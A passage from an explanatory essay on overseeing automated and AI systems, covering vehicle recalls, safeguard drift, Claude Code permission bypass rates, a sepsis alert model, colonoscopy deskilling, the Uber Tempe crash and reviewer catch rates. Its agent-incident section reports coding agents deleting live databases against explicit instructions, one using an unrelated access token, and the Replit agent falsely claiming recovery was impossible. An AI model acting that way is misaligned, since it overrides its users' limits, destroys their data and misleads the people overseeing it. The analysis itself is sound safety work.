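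The public may soon see more of the evidence. On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The release is due on 8 December and excludes exchanges about weapons and explosives. Messages from the second account are evidence about ChatGPT's behaviour and OpenAI's detection, but only the messages that reviewers could see in June 2025 bear on the referral decision.

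The conversations alone won't show how staff reasoned. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents for a separate investigation, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The police investigation is also still open.

### Tesla's recall and the crashes after it

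After a company acts on a warning, someone still has to establish whether the action worked. For cars, American law puts most of the burden of proof on the regulator. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must show a defect exists before it can force a recall.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and more checks on drivers' attention. NHTSA later said it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which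 foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to examine the remedy. It soon counted 20 crashes involving updated cars, and its preliminary tests had raised doubts about whether the update changed enough. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

The 20 crashes after the update aren't enough to tell whether it helped. Suppose the old software would have led to 20 crashes over the same period, and the update cut the expected number by a quarter, to 15. There would still be about a one in eight chance of 20 or more crashes. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and Tesla has those records.

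Testing the warning system is quicker than waiting for crash data. An engineer can look away from the road in a car with the old software, time the warning, and repeat the test with the new software. If the warning comes no sooner and the driver can ignore it just as easily, the update is unlikely to have solved the problem, whatever the crash count. A good result would be less conclusive, because drivers may learn to satisfy the new checks without paying more attention.

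NHTSA's inquiry into the remedy was still open in late 2025, about two years after the recall. During that time Tesla could truthfully say it had carried out the recall, but nobody had officially established whether it worked.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a fault that was much easier to check. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, Texas, the school district's buses carry cameras that record such violations.

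On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin district that software updates were in place. The district then recorded five more violations, bringing its total to 19, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one of the 19, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school.

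In December, Waymo announced a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools. The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

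Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since its update. The district counted 14 violations in roughly 11 school weeks up to 5 November and 10 in roughly seven school weeks afterwards, so the weekly rate stayed about the same. That doesn't support Waymo's claim, but it can't refute it either, because with numbers this small, chance could easily hide a halving of the underlying rate, and Waymo may also have been driving more.

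By the rule of three, even hundreds of clean encounters with buses would have been only weak support for the claim that the updates had resolved the problem, while one repeat of the fault was enough to disprove it. When Waymo told The Independent about the improvement, it was still reviewing data on the buses' light patterns that it had collected with the district. It would have been sounder to collect the data, reproduce the failure, and show that the new software handled it before reassuring the district.

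A software patch might not fix the cause of at least one later violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, is examining an incident on 12 January. The car had stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, which turned a correct stop into a violation. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause of this and the similar incidents.

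Nobody was hurt in the 24 Austin violations, but that record is compatible with an injury rate of roughly one in eight. Under the district's narrow request, Waymo would have lost a few hours of business on school days, which is minor compared with even a modest chance of killing a child. In Waymo's favour, passengers who couldn't get a driverless car might have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of such violations in the school year, mostly by people. Those totals can't show which kind of driver is worse unless we also know how often each meets a stopped bus.

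### How a good average can hide a fault

Waymo's overall safety record is good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is plenty of driving for comparing injuries, but it is much less informative about deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

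An average like this can be accurate and still give almost no information about safety around school buses. Suppose comparable human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped bus. With 82% fewer crashes, Waymo's cars would have 180. If they were ten times as dangerous as people around school buses, 10 of those 180 crashes would happen there. Fixing the fault completely would leave 170 crashes and change the overall reduction from 82% to 83%, so a company that watched only that figure would hardly notice the fault or the repair.

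Given their average safety record, taking all of Waymo's cars off the road could cause more injuries than it prevented, but that record is a poor reason to reject restricting the cars in the one situation where they are known to fail. Every car with the same software has the same fault, so the failure will recur wherever that situation arises, but a single good fix can remove it from all of them.

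On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones and one tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The cars could still use city streets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

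California's regulator could act on a handful of harmless incidents because Waymo needs its permission to operate. NHTSA has to build a case for a recall, and the Austin school district could only make requests. The California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), so the burden is now on the company. Waymo can't meet that burden with the 82% figure, because most of the miles behind it were probably on city streets. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

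Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them. That was consistent with treating the problem as a fault in shared software rather than something specific to California's roads. But it was also the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides because of safety problems on highways, so whatever convinced it to resume after the first pause had not been enough.

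By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters with freeway construction zones, all without a failure and on the software it intends to release, to show at 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 such zones. It could collect them with safety drivers at the wheel, and partly in simulation if the simulated closures resemble real ones. One failure would raise the total needed to about 4,700, and if engineers then changed the software to fix it, the count should arguably restart from zero.

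## How do safeguards weaken when nothing seems to go wrong?

Drift is gradual change that weakens a safeguard without anyone deciding to weaken it. It can put a clean test record out of date even when nobody changes the software. Drift is harder to trace than an AI company's rewrite of its safety policy because there is no decision to put a date on and often no record of how things used to be.

In the invented benefits office, the data, working practice and clerks' skill could all drift while the procedures manual stays the same. More claimants might take jobs that pay daily, so the software, built around monthly wages, misreads their earnings. Clerks who used to open every payslip might start opening only the odd-looking ones. Those who once worked out entitlements by hand might forget how after years of confirming the software's figures.

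### How an exception becomes the standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described drift in the American space shuttle program. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would never damage the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one. Engineers studied the damage and judged the remaining margin sufficient, and NASA kept flying. More than half of the missions from early 1984 onwards showed erosion or leakage at these joints. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, a joint on Challenger failed and seven astronauts died.

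Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. When an exception ends safely, people take the outcome as evidence that the exception was acceptable, and they start the next decision from the looser standard. In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, but the official judgement of how much damage was acceptable had shifted, and NASA had approved each shift in its own reviews.

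A safe outcome is evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. Suppose an exception is either harmless or causes a disaster one time in 100, and both seem equally likely at first. After n safe outcomes, the odds that it is harmless have grown by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.99^n

Suppose there is a 50% chance that skipping a safeguard is harmless and a 50% chance that it causes a failure 1% of the time. Twenty safe outcomes would raise the probability that it is harmless to only 55%, and 100 would raise it to 73%. By the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight.

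The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen attributed drift to pressure rather than precedent. His 1997 paper describes work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Together they tend to push it towards the accident boundary. People notice costs and effort every day, but they rarely see how close they are to an accident, especially when backups hide it. If one clerk skips a check and a colleague catches the error later, the first clerk never learns that the check mattered.

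The two theories overlap, since Vaughan also describes the pressure of NASA's launch schedule, but their predictions differ. If precedent drives drift and only one of two teams with the same workload has a scare, the other team should become more relaxed than the first, and more relaxed than its own record justifies. If pressure drives drift, shortcuts should increase when work gets busier and decrease when the safe method gets easier, whatever happened before, and a safety campaign should help only while somebody keeps it up.

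Researchers could separate them with an experiment in which people supervise a simulated assistant. They could randomly vary how many requests each person faces and whether the person's first shortcut ends safely or in a mishap. They could also ask participants to estimate the risk as they go, and compare those estimates with what the evidence supports. The comparison matters because it is reasonable to relax a little after a good record.

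Forward-looking tests would also address a weakness that both theories share. The theories rest largely on studies of accidents, where investigators already know which exception mattered. Organisations relax many rules without any accident, sometimes because the rules were too strict, but these cases are rarely written about.

### Half of users had written themselves an exemption

Claude Code's permission prompts are a rare case of a safeguard whose loosening can be measured. A user who tires of approving commands can write a rule that allows some of them without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions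 started with the prompts bypassed.

Many of the rules allowed almost anything. Anthropic says that 5% of users permitted any shell command, and another 43% permitted any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete or upload files just as a shell command can, so the second kind of rule is less restrictive than it looks. It isn't clear whether the percentages cover all active users or only those who wrote rules. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything.

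These figures measure how much less often the software interrupts people, not how much harm results. They count a user who bypasses prompts on a disposable virtual machine the same as one who does so on a company's live servers, where the risk is far greater. The prompts may also have provided little protection to begin with, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers refused.

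The growth may also overstate how much habits have changed. A rule stays in the settings until the user deletes it, so the share of users with a rule can rise just because people have had longer to write one. A better test would compare new users' behavior in their first month with that of users who joined a year earlier, also in their first month. The 25% figure doesn't have this problem because it counts sessions rather than past choices, but Anthropic gives no trend for it. If heavy users bypass prompts more often, fewer than a quarter of users may account for that quarter of sessions.

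Both theories can explain the pattern. Answering a prompt takes effort every time, and a rule removes that effort permanently, as Rasmussen would expect. People may also write a rule because the last 50 approvals ended safely, as Vaughan would expect. Anthropic's logs could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether people write rules during their busiest hours or after long uneventful stretches, and whether users tighten their settings after an agent damages something.

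Anthropic published the figures while arguing for auto mode, its replacement for the prompts, so it had a reason to present manual approval as no longer effective. Auto mode follows Rasmussen's logic, because an automatic check takes less effort than a prompt and gives people less reason to avoid it. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest rules while it is running, so counts of those rules mean less now that it is the default for many customers.

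### The sepsis alarm that Michigan switched off

The permission figures reflected a change in how people behaved around a tool, but at the University of Michigan's hospital it was the patients who changed. The hospital ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within six hours. Staff got an alert when a patient's score reached 6 out of 100.

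In April 2020, as the first wave of COVID-19 patients filled its wards, the hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had a fever from a virus.

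*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the surge at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than in the weeks before that case, but 43% more alerts a day (1,363, up from 953). The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations explain part of that rise, because they removed healthier patients from the count. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored incorrectly.

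Wong and colleagues didn't test how many of the alerts were right, so the surge doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues, however, call the alerts spurious. The two papers share an author, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee that switched the model off. Pausing the alerts could have been sensible even if the model was still as accurate as before. Wong and colleagues point out that accurate alerts can also disrupt care when staff are overstretched, and that hospitals had built their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis.

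Michigan responded fairly quickly, pausing the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Across the 24 hospitals, daily alerts were still normal in the second week and rose steeply in the third and fourth. If Michigan followed the same pattern, it paused them within about two weeks of the rise starting.

Nurses detected the problem. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Singh as saying that they reported a number of alerts that "felt untenable". Their reports reached a standing body, the Clinical Intelligence Committee, whose chair understood why a pandemic might make the model inaccurate. The committee already had the authority to switch the model off, so nobody had to work out during the emergency whose decision it was. Switching it off was also reversible, and little was lost by doing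 so because doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis without the alerts.

The fault was also unusually easy to notice because every unnecessary alert interrupted someone who could complain, whereas a missed case interrupts nobody. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the same program had predicted sepsis poorly among 27,697 Michigan patients in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, it flagged only 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right, or about seven false alarms for each correct one. This was poor performance from the outset rather than drift, but it shows that complaints reveal some faults more readily than others. Nurses' reports exposed the sudden flood of alerts within weeks, but it took a research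 project to count the patients the model had missed.

### Slow changes and the hospitals that watch for them

Most drift is slower than the drift a pandemic causes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time, but all four systems gradually got worse.

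The most common measure of such a model can miss the early stages of its decline. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. For a sepsis model in the study, it was 0.80 before deployment and 0.79 in the first six months. But the model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted risks match what happens, had already worsened. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in those six months. Afterwards, the slope fell to 0.69 and the ranking measure fell to 0.75. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, so hospitals that send an alert above a fixed predicted risk will alert staff about too many or too few patients, even if the model still ranks patients well.

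The decline in calibration was more closely associated with changes in how staff recorded and delivered data than with changes in the patients. Calibration was worse in periods when more of the expected inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results, were missing as the model ran, or when data arrived late. Changes in patients' demographics had only a weak and inconsistent association with calibration. Gradual changes in working practice can therefore alter the data a model receives. The study covers four anonymous systems in one organisation and shows only associations, so missing inputs may partly reflect something else, such as overworked wards.

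Missing data has an advantage as a warning sign because a hospital can count it immediately. Confirming whether a patient had sepsis took 3 to 14 days in Kopanitsa's study, and confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took 2 to 8 weeks.

Hospitals don't always check their AI models after adopting them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey of American hospitals in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after adoption, and 58% said they did so for most or all. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey but a slightly different group of hospitals in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, and put the share monitoring most or all at 53.3%.

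Only about 3% of the hospitals in Chang and colleagues' analysis said they monitored none of their models, but 18% didn't know. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anybody checks the models, it may be unclear who should receive a warning. Monitoring is probably somewhat worse than the survey suggests, because hospitals described their own conduct, about half of them didn't respond, and a single check shortly after installation could count as evaluation.

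The survey also covered who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds of hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force, as Michigan had, and 74% named more than one body. Several bodies may catch more problems, or each may leave the work to the others. The survey didn't cover which of them could switch a model off.

Hospitals' use of generative AI has since grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, most often to write notes from recorded consultations. Early adoption doesn't seem to have depended on good monitoring. In Everson and colleagues' 2024 data, 40.4% of hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 39.4% of those that monitored fewer or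 none. Experience with predictive models also may not fully carry over to generative AI. A hospital can check a predicted risk of sepsis against what happened to the patient, but it has to check a generated note against the consultation.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to work without AI

When a hospital switches off a faulty model, its staff must do the work unaided, and years of using the model may have made them worse at it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

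*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined past records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. Doctors there still did some examinations without it, depending on the date. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

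If AI caused the fall in detection, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found them. A centre that checked only examinations done with AI could have missed the change.

But this was an observational comparison of two short periods, and other things changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. The extra work may have left doctors more tired or hurried, which could explain the result without any loss of skill. The season or the mix of patients could also have contributed.

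The detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, according to the journal's media release on Scimex, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI three months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors' skills had declined by more than AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas or were examined more hastily. The second explanation would also account for some of the fall in detection without AI.

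A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three of them improved and three got worse. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was also not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

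Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI in their other examinations at the time, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a modest lasting loss, and it didn't count growths under 5 millimetres, which doctors may be most likely to overlook. A longer Japanese study found that detection without AI held steady over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. But ordinary experience over that time could have offset a loss caused by AI.

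A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, keep their workloads equal, and regularly measure how well both groups perform unaided. It should also test whether doctors notice growths that the AI fails to mark. None of these studies isolated that ability, although it matters most for overseeing the system. A doctor might still search well without the software but stop searching properly whenever it is on.

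Individual clinics can watch for lost skill by continuing to do some colonoscopies without AI and tracking each doctor's results. Trainees' patients would lose some protection in those procedures, because AI raised the less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so their patients would probably lose little.

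## Can oversight work when an action cannot be undone?

Michigan's hospital had weeks to notice that its sepsis alerts had become a burden, and switching them off still helped. Overseers don't always have that long. They can correct an error in the case at hand only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes permanent

Response time is measured from when the error begins. Detecting the error includes working out what a warning means, and deciding what to do includes passing the warning to someone with the authority to act.

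Suppose the hypothetical benefits office wrongly stops a claimant's rent money, and her landlord evicts her eight weeks later. A clerk who catches the error and restores the payments in week six could still prevent the eviction. By week ten, the office can repay the arrears, establish who was at fault and get the software changed for everyone else, but the claimant has already lost her home.

Overseers need to intervene before harm becomes permanent. An organisation can make this possible by helping them act faster or by making the harm take longer to become permanent. People can only speed up so much, so when software acts within seconds, most of the improvement has to come from giving them more time.

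### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

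| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
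| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alarm sounds and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software used most of the available time to classify Herzberg. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this and operators reported seeing it routinely.

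Uber had added the one-second hold so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. The hold gave the operator a chance to take over, but the car didn't alert her when it began. Removing the hold alone would not have prevented the crash, because by then avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than the software allowed. The software was also designed not to brake hard merely to soften a crash it couldn't prevent.

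The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British testing centre re-created the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car stopped in time or slowed considerably.

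Uber disabled the Volvo system because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash, which suggests it could have solved them before testing on public roads.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The alarm came far too late to help, so the person at the wheel could respond in time only by watching the road constantly. People are bad at sustained watching, especially when the system seldom fails. Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive.

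Uber had done little to guard against this. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber knew about the risk, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and attributed them to an "inadequate safety culture".

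Uber made its corrections after the crash that killed Herzberg, so they could protect only future pedestrians. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, installed a system that detects when the driver looks away, and cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. The lower speed reduces the braking distance by more than two-thirds, which gives both the software and the operator more room for error. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

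### Who took the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (WAMC, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that putting her in the car alone made an eventual crash inevitable. Uber did settle with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death.

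*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Tempe fits this description only partly. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, which was her job, and Uber's rules banned phone use. But Uber had designed a safeguard that depended on one person never losing concentration, and it rarely checked whether she was concentrating. Punishing her does not fix that design. Uber did change the design after the crash, so blaming the operator doesn't always prevent correction. But a company under less scrutiny might have hired a new driver and kept the same design.

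Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly when an accident attracts publicity straight away. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six massive overdoses. Inquiries had already placed the fault with the manufacturer when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, and the press blamed the computer. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. But early publicity can't be the whole explanation, because prosecutors charged Vasquez after the NTSB had published its findings about Uber. Prosecutors may find it easier to charge a person who broke a clear rule than a company that designed a bad job.

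### Agents that deleted live databases

Software can destroy data faster than anyone can react, although the loss is sometimes less permanent than it looks. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was also under a "code and action freeze". The freeze was evidently an instruction rather than a technical block, since the agent could still run the command.

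The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

A mistake like this can make a recoverable loss permanent if the user gives up or overwrites the old copies. After such an error, it is safer to check the documentation or ask the provider than to rely on the agent that made it. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

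Replit's remedies included automatically separating development databases from live ones. If an agent working on a development database has no access to the live one, it matters much less whether the agent follows instructions.

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, says that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a password or key. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

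The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept its backups on the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and the newest separate copy was three months old. PocketOS's written rules for the agent prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway.

Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, but Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately with "no recovery path". People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, and Railway extended this to API users after the incident.

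The 48-hour delay matters more than any improvement in PocketOS's vigilance could have. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was very fast for a person, but the deletion took only nine seconds. With the delay, he would have had almost two days left to stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts would also leave ample time to stop a deletion under the new API, but not under the old one.

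Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reports, but part of the harm was permanent. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The data was restored too late to prevent this disruption, so a recovery plan needs a time limit for restoring data as well as a copy of it.

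### How rare errors accumulate

An agent that rarely makes a serious mistake can still be likely to make one eventually, because it acts so often. Let p be the chance that an action is an irreversible error, n the number of actions and c the share of errors that a reviewer catches beforehand. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − c))^n

Suppose an agent makes an irreversible error once in 10,000 actions and takes 20,000 actions. Without review, the chance of at least one such error is about 86%. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of these errors, as Anthropic's human testers did with planted commands, the chance falls only to 82%. If the reviewer catches 89%, as Anthropic's automated checker did, it falls to 20%.

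Even the better reviewer mostly delays the first missed error. After 200,000 actions, the chance that it has missed at least one is back up to 89%. To keep that chance below 1% over 20,000 actions, a reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of errors.

These catch rates may not hold in real work, where a mistake can look like a sensible repair. At PocketOS, for example, deleting what seemed to be a test volume might have looked like one. If the checker missed 17% of errors, as an earlier version did in a small sample of real dangerous actions, the chance of an uncaught error over 20,000 actions would be 29% rather than 20%. Errors may also not be independent. If one misunderstanding causes ten deletions in a row, disasters will be larger but rarer than the formula predicts.

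### Giving people time to undo mistakes

A company can also make more errors reversible. Suppose PocketOS could undo 95% of its agent's destructive errors in time (an invented figure). Without any reviewer, the chance of a permanent loss over 20,000 actions would fall from 86% to about 10%, half the chance with the automated checker alone. Adding the checker would lower it to about 1%.

Backups are the most familiar way to make an agent's actions reversible. They need to be out of reach of whatever might destroy the original, which means separate storage and an access token that the agent doesn't have. They also need to be recent, since a company that copies its data every night can lose a day's work. Staff should practise restoring them, because an untested backup may be incomplete when they need it. Backups don't help if an agent publishes private records or emails them to a stranger, because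 the company can't retrieve the copies other people now have.

Delaying an action before it takes effect works only if somebody finds out about the action during the delay. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour delay starting at that time would end on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closed for the weekend could return on Monday to find its data gone. The provider should therefore notify a person when the delay begins, and the agent shouldn't be able to shorten it. Delays also have drawbacks, for example when a customer wants a company to erase personal data promptly.

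The delay also has to apply to the dangerous action rather than the protective one. Waiting 48 hours to delete a database keeps it safe, but Uber's one-second hold delayed braking while the car kept moving at about 40 mph. When an automated system can't tell whether an emergency is real, it should wait in the state that does the least lasting harm. For a database, that usually means keeping the data, but the right state for a car is harder to determine because unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end crash.

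Staged release limits how many people an error can reach before someone notices it. Suppose a faulty update seriously harms one user in 1,000. Releasing it to a million people at once would harm about 1,000, while trying it on 10,000 first would harm about 10. The company can then stop the release before the update reaches the others. Staging doesn't undo the harm to those 10, and it fails if the company moves to the next stage before the harm becomes visible.

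Spending limits cap losses in the same way. If an agent can spend $500 a day and its owner checks the account every five days, it can waste at most about $2,500 before the owner notices. Without the limit, it could empty the account in the first minute. The cap has to cover everything the agent controls, including other agents, because ten agents with separate $500 limits can lose $5,000 a day.

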